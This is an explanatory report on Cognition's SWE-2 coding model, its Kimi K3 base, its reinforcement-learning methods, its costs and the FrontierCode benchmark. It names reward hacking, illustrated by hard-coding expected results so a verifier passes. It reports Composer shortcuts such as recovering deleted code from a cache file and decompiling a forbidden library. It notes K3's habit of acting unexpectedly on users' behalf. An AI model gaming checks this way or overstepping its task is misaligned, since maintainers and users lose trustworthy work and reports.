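# SWE-2, Cognition's Coding Model Built on Kimi K3

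## What SWE-2 is and the terms needed to follow it

SWE-2 is an AI model that writes and edits software. The American company Cognition released it on 10 September 2026 for Devin, its software agent, which takes a request in plain language, such as a description of a bug, and does the programming with little supervision. Customers could use the model that day in Devin Desktop, a code editor, and Devin CLI, a command-line tool. The release post, *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026), also announced a rollout to Devin Web, which runs in a browser, and to a related product called Fusion. SWE-2 was Cognition's most capable model until 24 November, when *Introducing SWE-2.1* (Cognition, 2026) announced a successor.

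Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, a set of 100 coding tasks that Cognition designed, SWE-2 scored 50.0% and Fable 5.1, a model from the American company Anthropic, scored 50.9%. SWE-2 cost 64% less per task than Fable 5.1.

### The two companies and Devin

Cognition is a San Francisco company founded by Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan, who all won medals as competitive programmers. It first showed Devin in March 2024. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) described Devin as an agent with a shell (a window for typing commands to a computer), a code editor and a web browser, all inside a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment where a mistake cannot damage anything outside).

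The company has since grown quickly. Two days before SWE-2's release, Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) announced an investment of more than $2 billion at a valuation of $48 billion, and put run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at almost $900 million. By 3 December, Cognition (2026) was reporting a valuation of $78 billion and run-rate revenue above $1.4 billion. Its customers include the chip designer NVIDIA, Mercedes-Benz, GE Aerospace and the bank Citi, where 14,000 engineers have access to Devin.

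Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that Yang Zhilin, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin founded in March 2023. Kimi is the name of both its chatbot and its model family. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and put the model up for download later that month, less than seven weeks before Cognition released SWE-2.

Cognition lists Devin's typical jobs as handling tickets from a team's task tracker, building new features and internal tools, and reproducing and fixing bugs. Real Python's *Devin* explains that the cloud version works in a managed environment with its own shell, editor and browser, while Devin CLI works in the user's own terminal, on the user's own files, and can hand a job over to the cloud to finish. Devin Desktop combines an editor with a board that tracks all of a user's agents, local and cloud. It was called Windsurf until June 2026, according to Real Python's *Devin Desktop*.

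SWE-2 is a model, and Devin is the product that uses it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to generate text from the text it is given. On its own, a model cannot open a file or run a program. Devin supplies the files, the tools, the sandbox and the screen on which a person follows the work. Cognition can swap one model for another without changing the product. It calls itself an "independent agent lab", meaning that it chooses and combines models, including its own, and does not tie customers to a single supplier. Some of those models come from competitors. On a page published by Anthropic, Walden Yan praised Anthropic's Claude models as "natively agentic" and described the long set of tests Cognition uses to check that Devin still behaves as users expect.

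### One task from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an online shop lets its staff export a list of orders, but the export shows the wrong date for orders that came in near midnight. Someone writes a ticket about the problem and assigns it to Devin, with SWE-2 as the model.

Devin first sends SWE-2 the text of the ticket and a description of the available tools. SWE-2 returns a command, such as a search for the word "export" across the repository, which is the folder containing the project's code and its change history. Devin runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back. SWE-2 then returns another command, and the loop continues. Each pass through the loop is one step.

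The agent mostly starts by exploring the project, which means listing folders, searching and reading files. It may then write a short plan. Next it edits the code, in this case changing the function that converts times into dates and probably adding a test with an order placed at 23:59. It builds the project to check that the code still compiles, and runs the tests. If one fails, it goes back to reading and editing. When the tests pass, it commits the change, which records it in the project's history, and writes a closing message. In everyday use the result is usually a pull request, a proposed change that the people in charge of the project can inspect, send back or merge into their code.

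That whole sequence of reasoning, commands and edits, from the ticket to the closing message, is a **rollout**, meaning one complete attempt by the model at one task. Two rollouts on the same ticket can differ a lot because the model picks its words partly at random. One may find the faulty function at once, while another may spend twenty steps in the wrong folder.

The program that runs the loop is called the **harness**. Examples are Devin CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The choice of harness affects results. Kimi K3 was trained with all its earlier reasoning in its context, and according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), its output may become highly unstable if a harness fails to send that reasoning back at each step. A benchmark score therefore measures a model and a harness together, and two published scores for the same model can differ because the testers used different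 harnesses.

A person can judge whether the midnight bug is gone, but training and benchmarks involve too many rollouts for people to check. They need a **verifier**, the tests or grading program that decides whether a rollout succeeded. For the shop, a verifier could export a few orders with known times and compare the dates. A verifier checks only what its author thought to check, so a rollout might pass by writing the expected dates for those orders straight into the code without fixing the bug. This is **reward hacking**, earning the reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier without doing the intended task, and a model trained with a flawed verifier gets better at finding such flaws.

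The length of a rollout depends partly on the **effort level**, a setting that governs how much the model thinks and explores before it finishes. SWE-2 has three: medium, high and max. When Cognition ran the model three times on each FrontierCode 1.1 Main task, an average rollout took 53 steps at medium, 80 at high and 98 at max. At medium, the first real edit came after a median of 18 steps, so the model used about a third of a typical rollout to work out what to change. According to Cognition, the model plans more, reads more of the code and checks its work in more complex ways at the two higher settings, which gives it an edge on hard tasks. For a one-line fix, most of that extra work adds cost without improving the result.

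### From Kimi K3 to SWE-2

Large language models are trained in stages. In the first, **pre-training**, a developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text and code. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The pre-trained model contains a lot of knowledge about programming languages but is poor at completing tasks. **Post-training** is the training that follows, and it shapes how the model behaves and solves tasks.

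The main post-training method for coding agents is **reinforcement learning**, or RL. The model attempts a task, a verifier turns the outcome into a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the midnight bug and three of them pass. The training program shifts the parameters slightly, so that the choices in the three passing rollouts become more probable and those in the five failing ones less so. It repeats this many thousands of times on other tasks. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution, because the verifier only has to recognise one. For SWE-2, Cognition scored a successful rollout as 1 and a failed one as 0, then subtracted an amount based on the rollout's cost.

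In this report, a **base model** is the trained model that a company starts from when it does its own further training. Much of the field uses the term more narrowly, for a model that has only been pre-trained. SWE-2's base model is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had already pre-trained and extensively post-trained, including with RL on the same kind of coding work.

Cognition could start from K3 because the model has **open weights**, meaning that Moonshot AI published the numbers that make up the trained model so that others can run it and train it further under its licence. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. He credited Moonshot AI for consistently writing "open weight" and never "open source", since the licence requires large businesses that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with the company. LLM Reference's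 *SWE-2* (2026), an entry in an online catalogue of models, lists SWE-2 itself as proprietary, with its weights unreleased.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and SWE-2 has the same number, because further training changes the parameters' values but not their number. Using all of them for every token would be very slow and expensive, so K3 is a **mixture-of-experts** model, which uses only some of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token. Much of the network is made up of blocks called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. According to Moonshot AI, K3 has 896 experts and uses 16 at a time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper that examines the published model, puts the active parameters at 104 billion, just under 4% of the total. The computers that run the model still have to hold all 2.8 trillion parameters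 in memory, but the amount of arithmetic for each token is closer to that of a far smaller model.

Cognition is well funded, but building on open weights lets it skip pre-training, which at this scale takes vast amounts of data and months on thousands of specialised chips, and produces a general model that still needs all the later work. Cognition can concentrate on that later work, where it has an advantage because it sees every day where coding agents go wrong in real companies and can build training tasks around those failures. A strong base model also makes RL more effective, because RL strengthens behaviour that already occurs from time to time, and a strong model succeeds often enough on hard tasks to give RL something to strengthen. If a weak model fails all eight attempts at the midnight bug, every rollout gets the same reward of zero, and the training program has no basis for favouring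 one over another.

Cognition's further training of K3 added five to six points on many benchmarks, by its own measurements. This is a modest gain over an already strong base model, and most of what SWE-2 can do comes from Moonshot AI's work. Moonshot AI had already put K3 through extensive RL for coding, so more of the same might have added very little. Cognition's previous model also began as a heavily post-trained Kimi model, and *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) argued that the large gains from training that model further went against the idea of a "post-training ceiling".

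A company that builds on a base model also inherits its faults, and has to train them out or accept them. Moonshot AI lists "excessive proactiveness" among K3's limitations, meaning that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous. This is a significant problem in an agent with access to a company's code.

### Cost and the Pareto frontier

Providers charge for models by the token, but the price per token is a poor predictor of the price of a finished job. The more useful figure is the **cost per rollout**, the average dollar cost of one attempt at a benchmark task. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) calculates it from each model's public list prices, including any discounts open to everyone.

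Such a figure can be calculated from token prices. For K3, Moonshot AI charges $15 per million tokens of output, $3 per million of new input, and $0.30 per million of input that it has already processed and cached. The cache discount matters because an agent sends the same growing text back at every step. A rollout with 2 million tokens of cached input, 200,000 of new input and 40,000 of output would cost $1.80, with each part contributing $0.60. A model that charged half as much for every kind of token but needed three times as many of each would cost more, at $2.70.

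With a cost and a score for each model, a buyer can rule some models out and has to weigh up the rest. Three invented models show the idea:

| Model | Cost per rollout | Score | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2 | 40% | Yes |
| B | $5 | 50% | Yes |
| C | $6 | 45% | No: B is cheaper and scores higher |

A buyer who cares only about cost and score has no reason to pick C. The choice between A and B depends on whether ten extra points are worth paying $3 more per task for the work at hand. The **Pareto frontier** is the set of options for which no other option is both cheaper and better, which here means A and B. If C's cost fell to $4, C would join the frontier, because no other option would score at least 45% at that price. At $1.50, C would also push A off the frontier, because it would be cheaper than A and score five points higher.

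A model with several effort levels has a separate place on such a chart for each one. SWE-2 at medium, high and max counts as three options, each with its own cost and score, and a training method can move all three or only one. The subtitle of Cognition's release post, "Pushing the Pareto Frontier", refers to this kind of movement. In the headline comparison, SWE-2 cost 36% as much per task as Fable 5.1 and scored 0.9 points lower. Neither model is better on both cost and score, so a buyer who values the extra 0.9 points more than the savings could still reasonably choose Fable 5.1.

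## March to July 2026: the earlier SWE models and the first training on a Kimi base

Cognition worked out most of SWE-2's training methods on two earlier models. It made SWE-1.6 through a long run of reinforcement learning on a model it already used, and SWE-1.7 was the first model it trained from a Kimi base.

### SWE-1.6: a hundred times the compute on the same model

Cognition had introduced SWE-1.5 in October 2025 for its code editor, then called Windsurf. The model had hundreds of billions of parameters and produced up to 950 tokens per second on hardware from the chip maker Cerebras, according to TestingCatalog's *Cognition launches SWE-1.5 with 950 tokens per second*.

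SWE-1.6 started from the same pre-trained model as SWE-1.5 and ran at the same speed, but differed in its RL. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan et al., 2026) described a training system with about 100 times more compute, thousands of NVIDIA chips and many more training tasks. The preview version, from 1 March, scored 11% higher than SWE-1.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of long tasks in real software projects. AIGazine put its score at 51.7%, against 53.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex. Cognition checked that no project appeared in both the benchmark and the training tasks.

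The rollouts also got longer. ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a talk by Cognition's research lead Silas Alberti, reports that during one training run the share of tasks solved on an internal test set rose from 52% to 68%, while average reasoning doubled from about 4,000 to about 8,000 tokens. The extra reasoning was welcome on hard problems. But when Cognition's staff used the preview for everyday work, they saw it overthink, reason in loops and check its work far more than it needed to. It also ran commands one at a time when it could have run them in parallel.

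A model that scores higher can be a worse tool. The preview, for example, learned to search code with terminal commands and neglect the simpler search tools Cognition had supplied, because terminal commands can do more in one step. They are also harder for a person to follow, and a user who had to approve each one might face a new request every 10 to 20 seconds. Baronio and colleagues called this side of a model's behaviour "Model UX" (user experience) and pointed out that SWE-Bench Pro does not measure it.

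On 7 April, Cognition released the finished SWE-1.6, which its *Research* page describes as "optimized for both intelligence and model UX". For this version, the company repeated the post-training from scratch and added a length penalty, which reduces the reward for long rollouts. According to *Cognition*, a recruitment page on the site of the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown, the penalty kept the number of turns flat without lowering the share of tasks solved.

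### SWE-1.7 and the "post-training ceiling"

For SWE-1.7, released on 8 July, Cognition changed the starting point to Kimi K2.7, a model of roughly a trillion parameters. Pan and colleagues published scores for the base model next to those of the result:

| Benchmark | SWE-1.6 | Kimi K2.7 Code | SWE-1.7 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 9.4% | 30.1% | 42.3% | 43.0% | 46.5% |
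| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 39.7% | 72.7% | 81.5% | 84.2% | 86.9% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 58.3% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 76.8% | 84.4% |

FrontierCode is Cognition's own benchmark and grades whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change. Terminal-Bench tests command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Multilingual tests repairs to projects in several programming languages. In September Cognition gave SWE-1.7's FrontierCode score as 42.0%, which differs too little from the earlier figure to matter.

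Most of the improvement from SWE-1.6 to SWE-1.7 came with the new base, Kimi K2.7. On FrontierCode, K2.7 scored 20.7 points higher than SWE-1.6 before Cognition trained it, and Cognition's training added another 12.2 points. On the other two benchmarks, the new base accounts for nearly four fifths of the improvement.

The second step bears on the "post-training ceiling", the idea that RL can get only so much out of a given pre-trained model. On this view, after one developer has run RL at length, another round will add little, and real progress has to come from pre-training a larger model. A more specific version is that RL makes a model better at choosing solutions it could already find, without adding new ones. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 of 16 attempts before training and 12 of 16 afterwards. Its success rate has risen sixfold, but someone who could run it 16 times and keep the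 best attempt would have had a correct solution either way. If the tasks it failed in all 16 attempts before training stay unsolved afterwards, training has only made the model more consistent.

SWE-1.7 is good evidence that a model can still gain from further training after extensive RL. It scored between 4.3 and 12.2 points higher than K2.7, on which Moonshot AI had already done a great deal of RL. The largest gain in points was on FrontierCode, Cognition's own benchmark, which invites suspicion, but K2.7 also had the most room to improve there. In proportion to K2.7's failures, the largest improvement was on Terminal-Bench, where failures fell by about 32%, compared with 17% on FrontierCode and 16% on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Part of the improvement may still come from fitting the model to Cognition's kind of task and harness, which helps Devin's customers but doesn't make the model more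 capable in general.

These scores are averages, so they cannot settle the more specific version. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, a rival maker of coding tools that also trains Kimi models, tests it by tracking both the average score and the best of several attempts on tasks kept out of training. Both rose throughout the run, so RL seems to have brought new solutions within the model's reach, at least in that case.

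### Entropy collapse

A long RL run can stall well before it reaches any ceiling of this kind. At each point in a rollout, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. **Entropy** measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the tokens, where *p* is each token's probability. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split has about 0.08 bits.

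RL needs that spread because it learns from the differences between attempts at the same task. Entropy normally falls during training as the model puts more probability on fewer outputs. In **entropy collapse**, it falls so far that the model stops exploring, and the reward levels off within a few hundred steps. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that holding entropy above a set target let test scores keep rising, and that sampling more randomly lowered accuracy early in training but led to larger gains later.

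Cognition traced part of the collapse to very unlikely tokens. Pan and colleagues explain the mechanism with three tokens. The model gives each one a raw score, *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, where the first is somewhat higher than the second and both are far above the third. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*x*ᵢ) / (exp(*x*₁) + exp(*x*₂) + exp(*x*₃))

If the model picks token 3 and the rollout goes badly, the training program makes that choice less likely. The gradient of log *p*₃, which measures how much log *p*₃ changes as each score changes, is (−*p*₁, −*p*₂, *p*₁ + *p*₂). Because the outcome was bad, the program moves the scores in proportion to this gradient but in the opposite direction. Token 3's score falls in proportion to *p*₁ + *p*₂, while token 1's rises in proportion to *p*₁ and token 2's in proportion to *p*₂. Since *p*₁ is larger than *p*₂, token 1's score rises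 more, and the gap between the two good tokens widens even though the model picked neither.

For example, suppose three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and an unrealistically large step changes their scores by +0.60, +0.39 and −0.99. Their probabilities become 65.3%, 34.4% and 0.2%. If the update had only lowered token 3's probability and divided the difference proportionally between the other two, token 1 would have ended at 60.5%. Entropy falls from 1.04 bits to 0.95. Token 2 becomes less likely for reasons unrelated to its quality, even though it may well have led to a good solution.

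Not every update has this effect. Penalising the most likely token flattens the distribution, and so does rewarding an unlikely one. The opposing updates would cancel on average if rare tokens led to success as often as common ones, but a very unlikely token often appears in a rollout that has already gone wrong and will probably fail. Training therefore penalises rare tokens more often than it rewards them, and the small shifts accumulate over millions of tokens.

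Cognition's remedy was **top-p sampling**, a common way of generating text. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, and picks only from that group. Moonshot AI recommends a threshold of 0.95 for running K2.7, according to SemiAnalysis. With that value, tokens 1 and 2 in the example have a combined probability of 99%, so the model never picks token 3 and the training program therefore never penalises it.

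Removing unlikely tokens can protect variety because those tokens are mostly mistakes, and the variety worth keeping is among the plausible choices, such as whether to read the date function first or write a failing test. The drawback is that a rare token that would have led to a good result is never sampled. According to ZenML's summary of Alberti's account, Cognition's earlier runs would collapse after perhaps 200 steps, and the team would find a cause, fix it and restart, after which the new run would follow almost the same path before continuing past the old breaking point. By SWE-1.7, after many such fixes, the decline in entropy was almost imperceptible.

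### One training run on three continents

A coding rollout takes far longer to generate than an answer to a simple question because it may involve dozens of commands and a full run of a project's tests. Cognition therefore uses asynchronous RL, in which one group of chips generates rollouts while another updates the parameters, and neither waits for the other.

A poor split between the groups leaves chips idle. Suppose a batch of rollouts needs 6,000 chip-minutes to generate and 2,000 to train on. With 800 chips, assigning 600 to generation and 200 to training lets both groups finish in ten minutes. An even split would leave the training chips idle two thirds of the time. Baronio and colleagues used a calculation like this to make a first guess at the split for SWE-1.6.

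Cognition could not get one large block of chips soon enough for SWE-1.7, so it combined smaller ones. The training cluster was in the United States, and the clusters that generated rollouts were in the United States, Canada, Malaysia and Australia. The distance was workable because the chips did not all have to exchange data constantly. The distant clusters only had to send back finished rollouts with their rewards, which are small files, and collect new parameters from time to time.

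The parameters were the heavier load, since a full copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Cognition compressed the changes since the last version and sent them through object storage, an ordinary cloud service for large files. CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Baronio, mentions frequent hardware failures among the problems, but Pan and colleagues report that none stalled the run.

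In asynchronous training, the model that produced a rollout is out of date by the time the rollout reaches the training program, a problem known as staleness. If 2,048 rollouts are in progress and each training step uses 512 of them, a typical rollout is about four steps old, so training then uses choices that the current model might not make. In its earlier, smaller runs, Cognition corrected for this with importance sampling, which weights each token by how much more likely the current model is to choose it than the older one was. Even with no delay, the two groups of chips can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token, partly because the rollout chips calculate at lower precision. Cognition counted these mismatches, along with entropy collapse, among the main threats to a long run.

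### Summaries written by the model itself

A model's context window is the largest amount of text it can process at once. A coding agent fills it quickly with files, test results and its own reasoning. With **self-compaction**, SWE-1.7 summarizes its working state before the window fills up, then continues from the summary alone. For the midnight bug, the summary might record which function converts the times, which fixes have failed and which test still needs writing.

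Many harnesses ask a model for such a summary, but Cognition also used RL to train its model to write them. Cursor had taken the same approach with its Composer models, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains how the reward works. Each rollout consists of several stretches of work joined by summaries, and the final reward applies to every token, including those in the summaries. If a task fails because a summary left out something important, training makes similar summaries less likely. The model can also learn from rollouts much longer than its context window. In one case reported on the developer site daily.dev, an early version of Composer 2 compiled the video game Doom for an unusual type of processor over 170 turns, several times cutting more than 100,000 tokens to about 1,000. Cursor's trained summaries had half the error of those produced with a carefully written prompt and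 used a fifth of the tokens.

Compaction is still a weak point for models in general. *CompAct-Bench* (Maxm Pan, 2026) interrupted successful rollouts partway through, had various models compress the history, and let the same agent finish each job from the compressed version. Even the best models lost a good deal of accuracy when they had to compress heavily. Some of the loss came from missing facts and some from distorted ones. For example, a model could summarize an open question as a settled conclusion, and the agent would then act on it.

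Cognition combined self-compaction with what it called an alternating length penalty, meant to make the output concise without making it less correct. The name suggests that the penalty applied only in some phases of training. A permanent penalty could teach the model to skip tests, since that is the quickest way to shorten a rollout. Phases without the penalty could let the model recover any useful steps it had dropped.

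### Composer 2 and 2.5: another company's route from Kimi

Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 and Composer 2.5 in May, both trained from Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the same family as K2.7. Cursor had compared possible base models on their knowledge of code, their ability to keep track of a program's state and how well they predicted the text of Cursor's codebase.

Before RL, Cursor gave K2.5 a stage of continued pre-training, in which the model went back to predicting the next token on a very large dataset of mostly code. To check that this was worth the expense, the researchers gave three copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by the same RL. The better a copy had become at predicting code, the more reward it earned in RL. Cognition skipped this stage for SWE-1.7. It added one "for the first time" in November, according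 to its *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026), which announced a smaller model on an American base.

Composer 2.5 used the same K2.5 checkpoint with more elaborate RL. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a remedy for a basic weakness of giving a single reward at the end of a rollout. If one of hundreds of commands calls a tool that does not exist, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the error, such as a list of available tools, and measured how it changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint.

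Cursor also used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In some of these, an agent deleted a feature from a working project and Composer had to rebuild it, and the project's tests checked the result. Composer sometimes found shortcuts. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library it was supposed to do without.

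On Cognition's figures, SWE-1.7 is clearly ahead of Composer 2.5, by 42.3% to 25.6% on FrontierCode, 81.5% to 76.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 77.8% to 71.6% on SWE-Bench Multilingual. But Cognition had the better starting point, since Kimi K2.7 scored 30.1% on FrontierCode before Cognition trained it, already more than Composer 2.5, so the gap does not show that continued pre-training was a mistake. The figures also depend on the test set-up. Using its own harness, Cursor had reported 73.7% on SWE-Bench Multilingual for the older Composer 2, which is higher than the 71.6% Cognition reported for Composer 2.5.

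Users on Hacker News noticed that Cursor's model did very well on Cursor's benchmark and Cognition's on Cognition's. One suggested that each company drew its training data and its test from the same record of customer sessions, which would explain the match. That is a guess, but the two companies' charts do differ widely. Composer 2.5 ranks much nearer the top in an outside measurement than it does on FrontierCode. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Composer 2.5 a score of 63 on an index of coding agents, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, and that it cost $0.44 per task, compared with $4.14 for Opus.

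The companies also differed in how they disclosed their use of Moonshot AI's models. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 and confirmed the connection only after users had found references to it. Moonshot AI congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. Cognition named K2.7 in SWE-1.7's launch post and added the next day that it had trained SWE-1.7 specifically on trustworthiness because of concerns about Chinese base models.

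### Too much exploring on simple tasks

SWE-1.7 read a codebase thoroughly before it changed anything. This helped its scores, but users told Cognition that it explored too much and overthought simple tasks. Staff had made much the same complaint about the SWE-1.6 preview, and it came back even though Cognition had used a length penalty in both models.

The kind of penalty may be part of the reason. A command to open a file is only a few tokens long, while the file can run to thousands. If only the tokens the model writes are counted, reading one more file adds almost nothing to the penalty. That would fit the combination of concise reasoning and careful exploration that Pan and colleagues observed in SWE-1.7.

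Cursor's penalty for Composer 2 covered more. It took a weighted total, *x*, of the model's reasoning, its commands, the text those commands returned, its final message, and the number of tool calls and turns. It then subtracted an amount that grew more slowly as *x* increased:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

The constants *k* and *q* set the shape of the curve. With the invented values *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, going from 0 to 3 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, and so does going from 3 to 8, from 8 to 15, or from 99 to 120. The penalty for wasted steps is therefore greatest on easy tasks, where users notice them most, and the model can still search for a long time on hard tasks.

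Cognition wanted SWE-2 to stop the over-exploring. On FrontierCode 1.1 Main, SWE-2 at medium effort averaged 53 steps per rollout, against 127 for SWE-1.7, and scored higher. Cognition attributes the largest savings to more focused exploration. SWE-2 made its first real edit after a median of 18 steps, against 48 for SWE-1.7. But those steps are about a third of SWE-2's average rollout and nearly two fifths of SWE-1.7's, so the later stages of the work must have shrunk about as much, in proportion, as the exploring did. FrontierCode's tasks are also hard, so the figures are little evidence of how SWE-2 handles the one-line fixes that had annoyed users.

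## June and July 2026: FrontierCode, the benchmark behind the headline score

A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, may reject a change even if it passes every test. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured how often this happens. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The changes were attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems that grades each solution by running tests. Nearly all of them had passed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a given change.

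Maintainers are not perfectly consistent reviewers, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that their projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68%. Even when METR counted that rate as a perfect score, about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge. Some broke other code or failed to fix the reported problem. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR did not present the result as a fixed limit on what models can do, because the models dated from 2024 and 2025 and could not respond to reviewers' comments as a human contributor would.

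Tests can also reject good code. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently. Of these, 82 (59.4%) had serious flaws in the tests or the description, which amounts to 16% of the whole benchmark. One task's tests relied on a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed. OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen tasks or solutions during training. Given only a task's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix word for word.

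OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Software engineers reviewed the tasks flagged by an automatic filter and judged 249 of them broken. A separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15 to 24% of tasks are unsolvable. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and called for new benchmarks built by experienced developers specifically to test models.

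### Tasks from 36 open-source projects

Cognition had introduced a benchmark of that kind on 8 June 2026. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain that more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, using 36 repositories, and spent over 40 hours on each task. The 150 tasks therefore took more than 6,000 hours.

FrontierCode's maintainers chose the tasks by hand, some from chains of several related pull requests and some from freely worded requests. For earlier benchmarks, programs mostly collected past pull requests and turned each one into a task. FrontierCode's task descriptions are about a third as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. Each comes with the project's general guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and the agent has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

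The tasks form three nested sets. Extended contains all 150, Main the 100 hardest and Diamond the 50 hardest, so half of Main is Diamond. At launch, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had the best scores, with 13.4% on Diamond, 34.3% on Main and 51.8% on Extended. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37%. Because the sets overlap, these figures also give a rough idea of how each model did on the middle 50 tasks and the easiest 50:

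| Model | Hardest 50 | Middle 50 | Easiest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 13% | 55% | 87% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4% | 28% | 79% |

The results are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best effort level, which may differ between sets. The two models were fairly close on the easiest tasks and far apart on the middle 50, which accounted for about four fifths of Opus 4.8's score on Main.

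### From a code change to a score

The agent starts with a copy of the repository and one task, and works alone until it finishes. The grading program then puts its changes through several kinds of check:

- It adds hidden tests, which the agent has never seen, and runs them to find out whether the change solves the problem.
- It builds the project and runs the project's own checks on formatting and style.
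- It runs the agent's new tests on the original code, where they ought to fail. A test that passes on the unfixed code has not captured the bug.
- It checks the scope of the change, including which files the agent touched and how many lines it added.
- It has a language model read the change and judge matters that are hard to test, such as readability and good design.

The `get_annotation` problem could easily arise with hidden tests, because an open-ended task has many correct solutions that use different names. For such tasks, Cognition built a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to edit the hidden tests, or sometimes the submitted code, until details such as function names and error messages match. The grading program then runs the edited tests as usual. Lu and colleagues call this adaptive grading. It accepts good solutions that a rigid test would reject, but it relies on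 the language model not to edit away a real fault.

The results of all these checks go into a rubric, a list of criteria to which the maintainer has given different weights. Some are **blocking criteria**, requirements that a change must meet before the maintainer would accept it. A solution that misses even one of them scores zero. Any other solution receives the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

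score = *b* × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

Each *w* is the weight of a criterion, and each *c* is 1 if the solution meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. The factor *b* is 1 if the solution meets every blocking criterion and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the online shop's midnight bug were a FrontierCode task. The shop's invoices use the same date function as the order export, and the maintainer wants the fix to stay within the export code so that nobody alters the invoices by accident. An invented rubric, with two solutions, might look like this:

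| Criterion | Weight | Blocking? | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests find the right dates | 40 | Yes | Met | Met |
| The project builds and its old tests pass | 15 | Yes | Met | Met |
| The new test fails on the old code | 15 | Yes | Met | Met |
| Only the export code changes | 10 | Yes | Missed | Met |
| The fix uses the project's time-zone tools | 10 | No | Met | Missed |
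| The code is easy to read | 10 | No | Met | Missed |

Solution A is more elegant. It corrects the shared date function in two lines, passes every test and meets criteria worth 90 of the 100 points, but it scores 0% because it also changes how the shop dates its invoices. Solution B scores 80%, even though it is clumsy, with home-made time-zone code and confusing names.

Cognition runs each model five times on every task at each effort level, averages the results and reports the level with the highest average. This slightly favours models with many effort levels, because some of the difference between levels is luck. If a model produced Solution A twice and Solution B three times, its average score on the task would be 48% and its **pass rate**, the share of solutions that meet all the blocking criteria, would be 60%.

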